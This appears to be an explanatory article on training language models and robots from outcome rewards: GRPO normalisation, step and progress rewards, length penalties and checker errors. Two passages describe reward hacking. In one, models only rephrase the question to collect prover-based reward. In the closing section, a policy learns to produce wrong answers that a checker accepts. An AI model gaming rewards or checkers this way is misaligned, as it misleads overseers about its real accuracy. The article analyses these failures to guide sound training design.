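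Dividing by the spread also changes what the policy maximises across problems. In a large group the spread is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success, so the average update follows the gradient of p divided by this number, which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. An improvement from 1% to 2% on one problem therefore counts about four times as much as an improvement from 50% to 51% on another, although both add the same amount to average accuracy. A higher p is better under either measure, so a policy that solves every problem is optimal under both, but the two measures may favour different policies when improving on one problem means doing worse on another.

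In *TRiMS*, Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided advantages by the spread of rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group, because rare successes were making training unstable. In groups of 16, this cut the largest advantage from 3.75 to 1.88. Accuracy on a set of contest problems fell below 5% midway through training with the group's spread, but stayed above 10% with the batch's.

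### Getting groups with mixed results

Bian and colleagues found that, early in training, more than half of all groups contained no correct answer. They removed these groups, and those with only correct answers, before calculating the update. The removed groups would have contributed nothing to the update. Removing them makes every group in the batch informative but requires more sampling. At a 1% success rate, only about one in 13 groups of eight attempts has mixed results, so each usable group takes about 104 attempts. At 0.1%, it takes about 1,000.

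Easy tasks cause the same delay. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) stopped training on one set of robot tasks after 20 updates instead of 50, because nearly every group had begun to succeed, so the program waited a long time for a group with mixed results.

Choosing problems of suitable difficulty beforehand saves attempts, but it changes the objective to average success on the chosen problems. Larger groups of attempts help only to a limited extent, since at a 1% success rate, 53% of groups of 64 still contain no success.

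The most effective remedy is to start with a policy that already succeeds sometimes. One of Bian and colleagues' starting models already solved 82% of the competition problems in MATH-500 and 29% of those in AIME24, a harder set. Setlur and colleagues first trained their models to imitate correct solutions, including some the models had written. The robot policy in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* had learned from a single demonstration before reinforcement learning began. Pretraining therefore replaces much of the exploration that an untrained learner would have to do by chance.

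Another approach is to add a reward that separates attempts with the same outcome. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) does this in robot training and also tests a random reward for comparison. Adding a random reward nearly always makes the total rewards in a group differ, so the group passes a filter that removes groups with identical rewards, even though the differences don't show which attempt was better. The number of groups that pass is therefore a poor measure of whether an extra reward helps.

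### Rewarding the steps of a solution

Rewarding each step of a solution, for example for being mathematically correct, is a form of shaping. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which people marked each step of a model's solutions. A verifier, a model that judges solutions, performed about 8% better when trained on these marks than on final answers. However, Setlur and colleagues note that automatically generated step scores had improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome scores.

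"Rewarding Progress" argues that a step reward should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. To estimate this chance, a second model, called the prover, completes the solution many times from the same point. The table compares the possible scores using invented numbers.

| Step | Correctness | Chance of success after the step | Progress |
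|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | 1 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Makes a false guess that suggests a better method | 0 | 0.45 | +0.15 |

Each step starts from a chance of 0.30. Restating the question earns full marks for correctness, and the false guess earns none even though it helps.

Using the chance of success as the reward can be worse. When Setlur and colleagues did this with a strong prover, the trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it. If a prover succeeds 95% of the time from any point, every rephrasing earns 0.95 and the model can collect that reward repeatedly, whereas a reward for progress gives nothing for these steps.

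Progress is also a potential-based reward, with the prover's chance of success as the potential and no discount. Over a complete solution, the progress rewards sum to the final outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success. The final potential equals the outcome reward rather than zero, so adding α times the progress only multiplies the outcome by 1 + α and subtracts a constant. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewards of this kind preserve the best policy for any prover, whereas using the chance of success itself as the reward can lead to a worse policy.

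Setlur and colleagues' update doesn't fully inherit this guarantee. It scores a step by

Q(s, a) + α × (the step's own progress)

where Q is the model's own chance of success after the step. The score omits the progress of later steps, so the rewards don't cancel. Suppose a step raises the prover's chance by 0.3 but lowers the model's own chance by 0.1. With α = 1, the update favours the step. The prover therefore has to agree reasonably well with the model about which steps are good.

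#### Choosing a prover

If the prover is the model being trained, the extra term changes only the size of the update. If the prover always fails, or can recover from any mistake, its chance of success is the same after every step, so the term can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that samples K solutions from the model and keeps the best. If the model's chance of success is p, this prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

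Suppose one step leaves the model with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with a 30% chance. For K = 4, the prover's chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap grows from 20 to 42 points. For K = 32, they are 97% and almost 100%, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. In a search experiment, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The smaller model was the better prover for both sizes. The progress scorers needed their own training data, which came from completing many partial solutions.

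*Lifted State Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a smaller gain over GRPO. Its method trains a model to revise its answers and rewards each revision for lowering a learned "energy", which is lower for answers that pass the checks. The energy terms cancel over a sequence of revisions, but the penalties for editing and for extra steps don't. The model then learns to write the best revised answers directly. Averaged over six benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B scored 65.9% before training, 70.0% with GRPO and 71.8% with the new method. Training the model only to reproduce the selected answers gave 70.8%, so the step rewards account for about one point.

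### Is step feedback statistically necessary?

Step rewards might help because final outcomes contain too little information, or because current algorithms use that information poorly. Jia and colleagues address this question for learning from a fixed set of recorded traces. They prove that learning from total rewards is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Their method estimates the step rewards that best fit the recorded totals, then gives them to an ordinary learning algorithm.

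The result depends on how well the recorded traces cover the actions a good policy would take. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with one state and two possible actions at each. The recorded policy acted at random, and the best policy always goes left. At each step, the best policy goes left twice as often as the recorded one, but it follows the complete all-left route about a million times as often. An analysis based on complete traces would need to allow for the factor of a million, while the analysis by Jia and colleagues needs to allow only for the factor of 2.

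They can do this because many traces pass through the same state. In a single trace, an overestimated reward before that state and an underestimated one after it may cancel out. If traces with different beginnings and endings pass through that state, the errors can't cancel out in all of them.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it gets only one total reward per trace. For traces of H steps, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² traces to come within ε of the best policy, compared with a known minimum of H³/ε² when it gets a reward for each step. For 20 steps, the extra factor is 20. This factor comes from combining the rewards into one number, since their hard example has deterministic transitions and only two actions.

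This result doesn't extend easily to language models. If the state is all the text so far, then once two solutions differ, they never reach the same state again, even if they arrive at the same equation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then becomes coverage of complete traces, which brings back the factor of a million.

The guarantee also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie study tasks in which a trace succeeds only if every step does, so the outcome is a product. Even with good coverage, the number of traces needed can double with each extra step. In their 20-step example, a learner needs at least 262,144 traces to bring the average shortfall in success probability below 1/8. Chen and colleagues' two-step example, described earlier, also shows an exponential gap for learners that choose their own actions. Both are worst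 cases, and a pretrained model starts with knowledge that the theoretical learners lack.

### Being right in the fewest tokens

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't distinguish a solution of 500 tokens from one of 10,000. A designer can subtract a penalty λ for each token:

R = correct − λ × tokens

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of λ, the policy should save 5,000 tokens whenever this lowers its chance of success by less than 5,000λ. With λ = 0.00001, that is 5 percentage points. If a hard problem takes 12,000 tokens and the policy solves it 10% of the time, the penalty of 0.12 exceeds the expected reward of 0.10, so the best policy gives up immediately. Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes the incentive to give up, provided the total penalty for an answer stays below 1.

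GRPO can make even a tiny length penalty have a strong effect. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's coefficient, λ. The shortest answers then receive the same advantages whether λ is large or small. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the same happens in groups where every answer is wrong, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers.

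Bian and colleagues use a cutoff instead of a penalty. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem. If a correct one is shorter than 2,048 tokens, the cutoff for the group is 2,048, and otherwise it is 4,096. A solution that exceeds the cutoff fails. The objective is therefore to succeed before a deadline, which is tighter for problems the model can already solve briefly. The researchers added a cutoff of 8,192 tokens for Qwen3-4B, which tends to write longer solutions.

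The table compares each model before and after training. The last column is the average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Model | AIME24 tokens | AIME24 accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12,303 → 2,197 | 29.2% → 29.8% | 47.9% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10,689 → 1,531 | 51.7% → 49.6% | 62.2% → 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11,933 → 1,714 | 57.9% → 53.5% | 65.3% → 65.0% |

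The models wrote far less with little change in average accuracy, but the two stronger ones lost accuracy on AIME24, where solutions tend to be longest. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the largest loss, 4.4 points, equals about 1.3 problems on average.

The cutoff may hurt performance more than the table shows. The table compares the trained models with the original models, not with models given the same training without a cutoff. The tests also capped answers at 16,384 tokens, which may have truncated some of the original models' long solutions.

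Bian and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained with explicit length penalties. On the 1.5B model, LC-R1 halved the number of tokens, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 71.2% on MATH-500 and from 29.2% to 19.3% on AIME24. Laser, which adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the problem, cut tokens by 48% and scored slightly higher than the original on both benchmarks. LC-R1 used different training data, so the form of the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

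### Training robots on the outcomes of trials

Robots can make far fewer attempts than language models. Bian and colleagues used at least 150,000 answers for 300 updates with a batch size of 512. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* compared its method with policies trained directly in a robot simulator on 512 attempts per set of tasks in a short version and 2,560 in a long one. The paper's method lets the policy practise in a learned model of the world, where a vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. This reduces the need for real attempts, but errors in either model can affect the reward.

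Published success rates depend on how researchers choose which policy to report. SimpleVLA-RL, which uses GRPO with a binary reward, has a published success rate of 64.1% at lifting a pot. *Prism-GRPO* explains that this figure combines the best saved version from each of three training runs, while Prism-GRPO's own curves average five runs at the same point in training. Choosing the version with the best test results can also overstate its true success rate, because some versions score well by chance. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 60%, and each gets 50 trials, the best observed rate will typically be about 71%.

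Researchers haven't settled on an algorithm. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that both versions of GRPO it tested consistently did worse than PPO with a sparse success reward. PPO's critic may help because it can assign different values to different moments of the same trace. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists robot methods based on PPO, GRPO and a variant of REINFORCE, along with several that use denser rewards for progress.

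In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained physical robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each trial was labelled a success or failure, and a person could take over to correct mistakes. They trained a value network to predict the number of steps left until success, which turned the outcome labels into a form of minimum-time objective. They then trained the policy on all the recorded actions, with an extra input indicating whether each action had improved the predicted result. Setting this input to "improved" when the robot runs gives a better controller than copying the average behaviour in the data.

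On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The training also used demonstrations and human corrections, so these gains don't show how well outcome labels would work alone.

### When the checker accepts a wrong answer

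A policy trained on checkable answers maximises its chance of passing the check, which may differ from its chance of being right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a random 10% of wrong ones. If the policy is right with probability p, it passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. This rises with p, so the checker's errors add noise but don't change which policy is best.

Checker errors that the policy can learn to cause are more dangerous. If a model solves a problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts but in 1 of 100 writes a wrong answer that the checker accepts, about 99% of its accepted answers are wrong. Filtering out the groups in which every answer fails makes this harder to notice, because nearly all the remaining groups for this problem contain a wrong answer that the checker accepted. GRPO then gives that answer a large positive advantage.

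Even an accurate comparison of final answers can reward a guess. If a model guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options, it is right 25% of the time, and 90% of its groups of eight answers include both right and wrong ones. The filter keeps these groups, although they contain no evidence of good reasoning. AIME answers are integers of up to three digits, so a random guess is right only about once in 1,000 times, and fewer than 1% of groups pass the filter by luck.

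When a vision model judges whether a robot has succeeded, false successes are likely to harm training more than false failures, as they did in Lin, Baweja and Held's test with a simulated arm.

Errors in step scores can also add up. If a scorer gives each of 20 steps up to 0.05 too much, the total may be too high by 1, as much as the reward for a correct answer. Zhuang and colleagues prove that basing rewards on differences in energy limits this problem. If each energy estimate is wrong by at most 0.05, the total is wrong by at most 0.1, because the errors at intermediate states cancel. An error at the final state remains, so this doesn't help when the scorer rates a wrong final answer above a correct one.
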